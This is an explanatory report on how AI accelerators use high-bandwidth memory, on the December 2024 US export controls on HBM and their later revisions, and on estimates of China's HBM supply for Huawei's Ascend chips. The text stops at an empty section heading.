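# Memory-saving AI techniques and the US export controls on high-bandwidth memory

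## What do AI chips use high-bandwidth memory for?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to most leading AI chips. Manufacturers make it by stacking thin pieces of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and placing the stack beside a processor on a very wide connection. In December 2024, the United States restricted the sale of HBM to China. Chinese laboratories have since published methods, often with open code, for training and running large AI models in much less memory. Whether these methods can make up for the restricted hardware depends on what data a chip keeps in HBM and how often it has to fetch that data.

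### The chip package

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a package containing several pieces of silicon called dies. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, from the HBM stacks, which hold the data. Both sit on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon containing only dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short connections carry far more data than the wires on a circuit board could. The H100, which NVIDIA (2022) introduced with its Hopper design, has one logic die of 814 square millimetres and five HBM stacks that together hold 80 GB. A single logic die can't be made much larger than that, so the later Blackwell chips join two logic dies and surround them with eight HBM stacks.

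An accelerator's memory capacity is how many gigabytes its memory can hold, and its memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move between that memory and its arithmetic units. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives round figures for one stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and one module of DDR5, the DRAM found in ordinary servers. The HBM4 stack holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, while the DDR5 module holds 64 GB but delivers only 51 GB per second. Reading 48 GB therefore takes about 0.03 seconds from the stack and nearly a second from the module.

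LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones, likewise provides little bandwidth for its capacity. In Ma and Patterson's figures, a 16 GB module also delivers 51 GB per second. A designer would need 32 of these modules to equal the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. They would hold 512 GB, more than ten times as much as the stack, and draw about 96 watts, compared with the stack's 40. Matching HBM's bandwidth with other memory is much harder than matching its capacity, which is fairly easy.

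Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### What fills the memory during training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, often in a format called BF16. At two bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which is more than a single H100's memory can hold.

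Training needs several more numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which indicates the direction and strength of the change the weight needs. The optimizer, the procedure that makes the change, also stores values. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Many training set-ups also keep a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. *SlideDP* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models across several accelerators, gives the sizes per parameter, which can be used to calculate the totals for a 70-billion-parameter model.

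| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of weights (32-bit) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages (32-bit) | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

*MegaTrain* (2026) gives a lower minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB, because it leaves out the master copy. Even that would fill the memory of more than ten H100s before training had processed any text.

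Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the model produces on the way forward. It uses them again on the way back to compute the gradients. Their size depends on how much text the accelerators process at once. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), optimizer values make up a large share of the memory used when batches are small, while activations can account for nearly all of it when batches are large. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind researchers, gives the example of a model with 13 billion parameters, which might need 40 GB for its weights, 100 GB for optimizer values and about 2.5 TB for activations. The activation figure already assumes that training discards most activations and keeps one checkpoint per layer.

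### What fills the memory in use

After training, a model no longer needs memory for gradients and optimizer values, and its activations take up almost none. The same 13-billion-parameter model needs 26 GB for its weights. It also needs a growing amount of memory for the KV cache, which stores data the model uses to relate tokens to one another.

In each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d is the length of a key. This operation is called attention, and each layer runs several copies of it, called heads, in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens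 do not change as the text continues, so the accelerator can compute them once and store them instead of reprocessing the entire text for each new token.

The size of the cache follows from a simple product:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache. A text of 131,072 tokens, which developers usually write as 128K, therefore needs about 43 GB for its cache alone.

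The size of this cache depends heavily on the model's design. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate that the older Llama 2 7B, a tenth the size of Llama-3-70B, would need 69 GB at the same length, about five times the size of its weights, though it wasn't built to handle text that long. Llama 2 7B keeps separate keys and values for every head, whereas Llama-3-70B shares each set among eight query heads. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the cache further.

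Mixture-of-experts models also change the balance between how much data a chip must store and how much it must read. They divide much of the network into expert sub-networks, 256 per layer in DeepSeek-V3, and use only a few for each token. Any token may use any expert, so all of them have to stay in memory. According to Patel and Singh's table, Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion at a time. It therefore needs 93 GB of capacity, though generating one token for one user requires reading only about 26 GB.

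### Prefill and decode

Running a model has two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the KV cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Each token requires a full pass through the model.

At every decode step, the accelerator reads the weights and the KV cache from HBM again. It cannot keep them closer to the arithmetic units because the H100's largest on-chip cache, for example, holds only 50 MB, a tiny fraction of even a small language model. Ma and Patterson note that Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory. Language models became too large for that memory, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

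### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

Whether bandwidth or arithmetic sets the pace depends on how much calculation the accelerator does with each byte it fetches. This ratio is the arithmetic intensity of a task:

arithmetic intensity = arithmetic operations ÷ bytes read from memory

An accelerator's ridge point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. If a workload performs fewer operations per byte than this, bandwidth limits its speed because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. If it performs more, the arithmetic rate is the limit.

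The H100's ridge point takes some care to calculate. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second (TFLOP/s) and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. But as the textbook's chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* points out, the first number assumes that the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. For ordinary dense calculations the figure is half as large, 989.5 TFLOP/s. Dividing gives

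989.5 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte.

According to the textbook, H100s usually achieve only 80–85% of their claimed peak arithmetic rate, which would lower the working ridge point to perhaps 240 or 250.

The intensity of decode for a single user is far below either number. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition and occupies two bytes in BF16, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which fits on one H100, reading the 16 GB of weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would produce tokens no faster. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the reading time but raise the intensity only to 2 operations per byte.

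Low memory bandwidth slows prefill much less than decoding, because the accelerator can read a weight once and apply it to every token in the prompt. The arithmetic intensity of these multiplications is roughly equal to the number of tokens, so a prompt of more than about 300 tokens is enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Huawei appears to have designed its Ascend 950 with this in mind. Epoch AI believes that one version, intended for prefill, uses memory similar to LPDDR, which saves scarce HBM for the version with higher bandwidth.

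### Batching

Providers of AI services seldom run decode for one user at a time. They group many requests into a batch, and the accelerator reads each weight once per step for all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the time per step for short texts as the larger of two quantities:

time per step = max(bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic rate)

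As long as reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, additional users add almost no time. For BF16 weights on an H100, the two times are equal at a batch size of about 295, the same number as the ridge point.

Batching works for weights because every user shares them, but each sequence has its own KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens the cache to a private notebook, and doubling the number of sequences doubles the number of notebooks to reread. The arithmetic doubles too, so attention performs the same number of operations per byte at any batch size. That number is about 1 for a model with separate keys and values for every head. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, which raises it to 8, still far below 295.

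Long texts therefore undo much of the benefit of batching. Singh calculates that with one user, Llama-3-70B's context must reach 427,000 tokens before the model reads as many bytes from the cache as from the weights. With 32 users, this happens at 13,400 tokens per user, and with 256 users, at 1,700. At a context of 128,000 tokens, no batch size can raise the overall intensity of decode above roughly 11 operations per byte.

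The caches for a large batch must also fit in memory, so capacity begins to affect speed. The textbook's inference chapter calculates speeds for the older 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 8,192 tokens per user, on eight of Google's TPU v5e accelerators, which have 128 GiB of HBM in total. It then repeats the calculation with a cache one-fifth the size. The speeds are theoretical upper limits for all users combined.

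| Users in batch | Memory, full cache | Tokens per second | Memory, one-fifth cache | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 GiB | 201 | 27 GiB | 240 |
| 16 | 133 GiB | 788 | 47 GiB | 2,212 |
| 64 | 455 GiB | 923 | 112 GiB | 3,757 |
| 240 | 1,634 GiB | 964 | 348 GiB | 4,529 |

Memory runs out at about 16 users with the full cache, but 64 fit comfortably with the smaller one, and the maximum total output is nearly five times as high. Output rises partly because there are fewer bytes to read per user, and partly because a larger batch fits in memory, so each reading of the weights serves more users. For a single user, the same compression raises the speed by only a fifth. A claimed speed-up from a memory-saving method therefore means little unless the batch size and text length are also given.

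In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens in a batch use different experts. The accelerator therefore reads many more experts than any one token needs, and each expert's weights serve only part of the batch. Getting the full benefit of sharing weight reads across tokens takes a larger batch than in an ordinary model. The larger batch requires more memory for caches, in addition to the memory that idle experts already occupy.

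So a shortage of capacity can slow output, and a method that saves capacity may or may not reduce the bytes an accelerator has to read at each step. For China, the open questions are whether software savings can replace the HBM its companies cannot get, and whether capacity or bandwidth is scarcer.

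## What does the December 2024 rule restrict?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, restricted HBM in a long amendment to the US export regulations, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It issued the amendment as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31. Shipments already in transit on January 6, 2025 could go ahead if they were complete by February 3, so Chinese buyers had a few more weeks to add to their stockpiles.

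The bureau argued that faster processors cannot reach their full speed without matching increases in memory capacity and bandwidth. It also noted that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the imports would slow China's attempts to produce its own advanced AI chips. The bureau's larger concern was that such chips could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

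### The new entry for HBM

US export regulations list restricted goods under numbered entries. Entry 3A090 already covered advanced AI chips, and the rule added a paragraph to it, 3A090.c, for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

If the stack has its own package, the calculation uses the package's area and bandwidth. The entry applies to any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the HBM standards set by JEDEC, an industry body. A manufacturer can't avoid the control by giving a similar product a different design or name.

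The bureau chose to limit bandwidth density rather than bandwidth because chip designers could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. For example, they could replace a stack that delivers 800 GB per second from 100 square millimetres with four stacks that each have a quarter of the area and bandwidth. Each smaller stack would deliver only 200 GB per second, but its bandwidth density would still be 8 GB per second per square millimetre.

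Exporters need a licence to send this memory to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one to supply it elsewhere to a company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. The bureau presumes that it will deny applications to supply Chinese companies. It presumes approval for companies that operate in China but have their headquarters and ultimate parent outside the embargoed countries, such as an American firm with a packaging plant there.

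### Which memory exceeds the threshold

According to Mujtaba, in *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 High Bandwidth Memory Standard*, an HBM3 stack delivers up to 819 GB per second. Its area follows from a figure in SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, which puts the bit density of SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. A 16-gigabit die therefore covers about 100 square millimetres, and stacking more dies on top does not change the footprint. The density is

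819 GB per second ÷ 100 mm² ≈ 8.2 GB per second per mm²,

or about four times the threshold. The estimate does not need to be precise, because an HBM3 stack would have to cover more than 400 square millimetres to escape the control.

The table assumes the same area of 100 square millimetres for other generations. Their actual sizes differ somewhat, so the last column gives the area at which each would drop to the threshold. The HBM3E bandwidth comes from AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*, which uses Micron's earlier name for the product. The HBM4 figure is the maximum in JEDEC's April 2025 standard and is higher than the 1,638 GB per second that Ma and Patterson used.

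| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² | Area at which density is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, original speed | 256 | 2.6 | 128 mm² |
| HBM2E | 460 | 4.6 | 230 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 | 8.2 | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 12.0 | 600 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 20.5 | 1,024 mm² |

An HBM4 stack running at that speed would need to be about a quarter larger than the H100's logic die to fall outside the entry. The bureau said that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold.

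Ordinary DRAM is far below the threshold of 2 GB per second per square millimetre. A 16 GB LPDDR module that delivers 51 GB per second would have to fit into about 26 square millimetres to reach it. SemiAnalysis gives a bit density of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for one of SK Hynix's DDR4 chips, and at that density a single 16-gigabit die covers about 54 square millimetres. Even if a manufacturer stacked the module's eight dies in one column, the bandwidth density would be less than 1 GB per second per square millimetre.

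Capacity is not part of the test, although the bureau gave it as one of its reasons for the control. A Chinese company can buy hundreds of gigabytes of LPDDR without needing a licence under this entry. Other restrictions may apply if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

### Stacks made outside the United States

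Much of the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, so a rule limited to American exports would have had little effect. The bureau extended its control through an existing provision, the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign goods if they were made using specified American technology or software. It also applies if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is a product of that technology or software.

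Nearly all chip factories use some American equipment. In the part of the rule on manufacturing tools, the bureau presumes that every integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool. Under that presumption, a South Korean manufacturer needs an American licence to send HBM to China even if the stack contains no American parts.

### License Exception HBM

The rule also created License Exception HBM, which lets companies ship some slower stacks without applying for a licence. It covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre. At a footprint of 100 square millimetres, the original HBM2 would qualify, but HBM2E and later generations would not.

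The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a specified allied country and cannot have a Chinese parent company. The designer of the chip that will contain the memory must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must send them straight to the packaging site, with no distributor involved in either step. The designer does not have to be American or allied, as long as no other rule bars it from receiving the memory. But the finished chip must stay below the performance thresholds for AI chips, apart from a limited allowance for work under a temporary licence. It also cannot be packaged at a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips.

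The requirements after packaging depend on who runs the site. An American or allied packaging company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the named designer. Any other company must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside before passing the chips on. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, the exporter must stop shipments to that customer or site until it resolves the discrepancy. It must report any unresolved discrepancy to the bureau within 60 days.

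The temporary licence allows non-Chinese companies to continue assembling and testing HBM products in China for customers elsewhere. It also permits the use of HBM in products that are not restricted AI hardware, such as consumer electronics. The rule set the licence to expire for HBM on December 31, 2026.

### Memory already packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c applies to HBM sold on its own. It no longer applies once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, provided that processing is the main function of the combined product. The entry still covers HBM attached to a small logic chip that only manages the memory's connections.

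Finished AI chips have their own thresholds, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which depend on arithmetic speed and not on memory. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The TPP calculation uses the speed for dense arithmetic. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of such dies, so its performance density is about 19.

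| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that are not for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

Because these thresholds do not cover memory, a chip with modest arithmetic speed could be exported to China with a large amount of HBM. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, was one such chip. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just outside every row of the table. Yet it came with 96 GB of HBM3 and a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, more than the H100 has. Bandwidth usually limits the speed of text generation, so the H20 could generate text faster than the H100, which the United States had barred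 from export to China.

### Equipment for making HBM

The rule also restricts several of the machines Chinese manufacturers need to make their own HBM, since restricting imports would achieve less if they could do so quickly. The layers of an HBM stack communicate through vertical connections called through-silicon vias. To make them, a manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with metal and later thins the wafer from the back until the metal is exposed.

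The rule covers machines for both kinds of etching. It controls tools for making the holes if they can etch at least ten times as deep as the hole is wide, at more than 7 microns per minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, holes this deep are typical of advanced packaging, and the speed and uniformity matter for mass production. Tools for exposing the connections are controlled if they can detect when to stop and compensate for small differences in wafer thickness. The rule also controls design software for packages that combine several chips.

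Other provisions restrict equipment for making the DRAM dies themselves. Each memory cell stores its bit in a capacitor, which manufacturers have to make narrower and deeper as the cells shrink. The rule covers tools that etch capacitor holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, as well as tools that line very deep holes with special insulators. The most specialised tools need a licence for any destination in China. Tools that also have legitimate uses in older chips need one only for certain buyers or purposes.

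The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which matters because many more goods need a licence if they are going to a factory that makes advanced chips. The old definition was based on the size of the circuit features, with a limit of 18 nanometres, so manufacturers could stay outside it while packing cells more closely or stacking dies. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint.

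The rule divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint, so HBM meets the definition even when the individual dies are old. One layer of SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the limit, but two layers store 0.32, which is above it, and eight store 1.28. The bureau wrote that it mainly wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially for HBM production.

Foreign-made equipment can also need a US licence if it contains a chip made with US technology. The bureau exempted most exports from a group of partner countries that can impose their own controls, so the effect depends partly on what those governments do. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit*). Some of them face additional restrictions on foreign-made tools.

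### Changes up to December 2026

The bureau amended and clarified the rule six weeks later, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The new provisions mostly targeted Chinese designers who misstate a chip's performance when they order it from a foreign factory. Previously, a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors was a warning sign for factories. But the bureau had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the AI thresholds, and that customers could have a die packaged elsewhere into a more powerful chip. It therefore made manufacturers treat many advanced logic chips as restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company, or other evidence, showed otherwise.

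Policy on finished chips changed more often. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, even though the chip was below the published thresholds. In July, NVIDIA announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

The bureau loosened its policy further in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 GB of HBM3E and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, meets both conditions. Exporters have to report how much memory the chip contains, but neither limit depends on that amount. A Chinese company that cannot buy HBM3E stacks may therefore be able to get the same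 memory inside an H200.

To get approval, the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number of chips that the exporter has sold for use in the United States. This limit would be hard to meet for a chip made specifically for China, such as the H20. Congress had considered a similar priority for American buyers in the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December.

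The January policy did not extend to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms already faced limits on buying advanced AI chips when the United States issued guidance on those purchases in mid-2026. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction.

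In November 2026, the bureau issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule took effect on November 19, with public comments open until January 19, 2027.

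According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim final rule leaves stand-alone HBM out of the new data-centre control, but HBM keeps its separate entry, 3A090.c. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips from January 2025 that the government never enforced. It preserves the worldwide reach of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which brings South Korean HBM under American law. The law firm noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip diversion to China.

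## How much high-bandwidth memory can China still get?

Chinese chip designers have four sources of HBM: stacks they stockpiled before the December 2024 rule, memory inside the NVIDIA chips that the United States still allows into China, smuggled stacks, and domestic production. In 2025 they relied mainly on the stockpile. Analysts expected it to run out by the end of 2026, when Chinese factories would only be starting to replace it. Most supply estimates are for Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, which sells its accelerators under the name Ascend.

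### The stockpile

American officials and news reports had signalled the restrictions for months, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. It estimates a total of 13 million once other suppliers and indirect shipments are included. Both figures are often given for the stockpile, but the smaller one covers only Samsung's direct sales.

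Most of the stockpile was 16 GB stacks of HBM2E. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs eight of these, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million GB of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more Ascend 910C chips. By then Huawei had built roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. In the model, one chip in five fails during packaging and its memory is lost, so this production used about 122 million GB. The estimate assumes that Huawei had received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million GB.

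The remainder depends heavily on the starting figure. With 11.4 million stacks and the same assumptions, Huawei would have had enough for only about 150,000 chips. Some of the other 1.6 million stacks may have reached China after the rule took effect. Epoch AI treats all 13 million as earlier purchases and adds smuggled memory separately, so it could be counting some stacks twice.

### Memory inside NVIDIA chips

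Chinese companies also receive HBM when the US government lets NVIDIA sell them finished chips. This memory stays with NVIDIA's processors, so it adds to the computing power available in China but does not help Huawei build more Ascends. Epoch AI's model of Ascend production leaves it out.

The quantities could still be large. At 141 GB each, 100,000 H200s would bring in about 14 million GB of HBM3E. That is about 60% of the domestic HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into Huawei's chips in 2026. The actual total is hard to estimate because US policy on these sales has changed repeatedly.

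### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggling on the published revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It treats revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converts that revenue into gigabytes at an assumed $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. Huawei's share would be enough for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the newer 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and presents it as a scenario.

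The method misses any memory that arrived through other companies, so its estimate could be too low. It could also be too high, because the memory may have sold for more than the assumed price. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would correspond to half as much memory. Sources quoted in Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) said that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

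Analysts also disagree about whether the flow through these distributors continued. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed it had stopped, since the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they thought there could be other sources. In June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel wrote in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3.

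Epoch AI also calculated an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. At $15 per GB this would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Huawei's computing output would rise from about 1% of NVIDIA's to about 11%.

### Production by CXMT and XMC

China's best prospect for a lasting supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM manufacturer. It was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with about 10% of revenue, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But almost all of its sales are ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers CXMT can process each month and how many of those it assigns to HBM. Their figures from 2026 onwards are forecasts.

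| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM also earned higher margins during the memory shortage of 2026. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing set out plans to invest 29.5 billion yuan without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the share to rise, partly because they think the Chinese government will press the company to supply the country's AI chip designers.

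Many of the stacks CXMT makes are also unusable. In Wang and colleagues' model of its eight-layer HBM3, about 35% of the dies pass testing on the wafer and about 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. They consider stacking the main obstacle, because dies can crack, warp or bond badly, and they expect lower yields for twelve-layer stacks.

XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, is the other domestic supplier in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

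### Where CXMT stood in December 2026

Two reports from late 2026 seem to conflict, but earlier reporting shows how both can be true. On November 25, Downing wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet. On December 7, EconoTimes reported in *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) that CXMT was already making limited amounts of HBM3E.

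The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report, at the end of August, that CXMT was producing HBM3E in small quantities. The article cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory with their processors and hoped to use it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called the small-scale production risk production, meaning early manufacturing before a product has passed all its tests.

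The yield figures come from Reuters' October report, which also relied on two unnamed people. They said only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers, and one source expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The 20–30% range is close to Wang and colleagues' 25%, although their model was for the older HBM3.

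In December, EconoTimes repeated the same yields and said production was under way, but it named no source for the second claim. That claim fits the schedule Reuters had reported, but it is weak evidence that CXMT kept to it. Together, the reports suggest that CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E and that customers had samples, but there was no good evidence of volume production.

The memory may also be slower than its name implies. One of Reuters' sources said that in testing it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The source also expected it to cost more than comparable foreign products. At yields of 20–30%, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much material as SK Hynix for each usable unit.

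### Ascend production in 2026

Epoch AI combined these sources in a September 2026 model of Huawei's output. Its median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations. Epoch AI matched each supply of memory with the Ascend version that could use it. The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by the memory in each one.

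| Source of memory | Chip | Units | Memory in finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory similar to LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | 96 million GB |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 55 million GB |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 23 million GB |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 8 million GB |

Half of the chips contain no HBM. Of the 750,000 that do, only about a third use Chinese-made HBM. The 430,000 older 910Cs depend on a stockpile that Huawei cannot renew, so maintaining the same output in 2027 would require either much more domestic HBM or much more smuggling.

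Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than the supply of logic dies does. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that domestic HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that Chinese officials in trade talks asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines.

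Some parts of the model are better supported than others. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the figures for smuggled memory are based on the two distributors' revenues. The domestic estimate starts from SemiAnalysis' forecasts of CXMT's wafer production. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each forecast rate at the end of the year and that finishing a chip takes five months from the start of its wafer. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

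Even after that reduction, 240,000 looks high. These 950DTs need four stacks each, or 960,000 in all. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, plus XMC's smaller output, so CXMT would have to make roughly 1.1 million good stacks, and more if some chips fail in packaging. With the five-month delay, it would have started work on them by about July. Yet in June, Wang and colleagues believed CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3, and the later reports describe only samples and small quantities of HBM3E.

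Huawei may have a supply that outsiders have not identified. It uses its own names for the memory in the 950 series, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had not disclosed where or how the memory was made.

### The gap with NVIDIA

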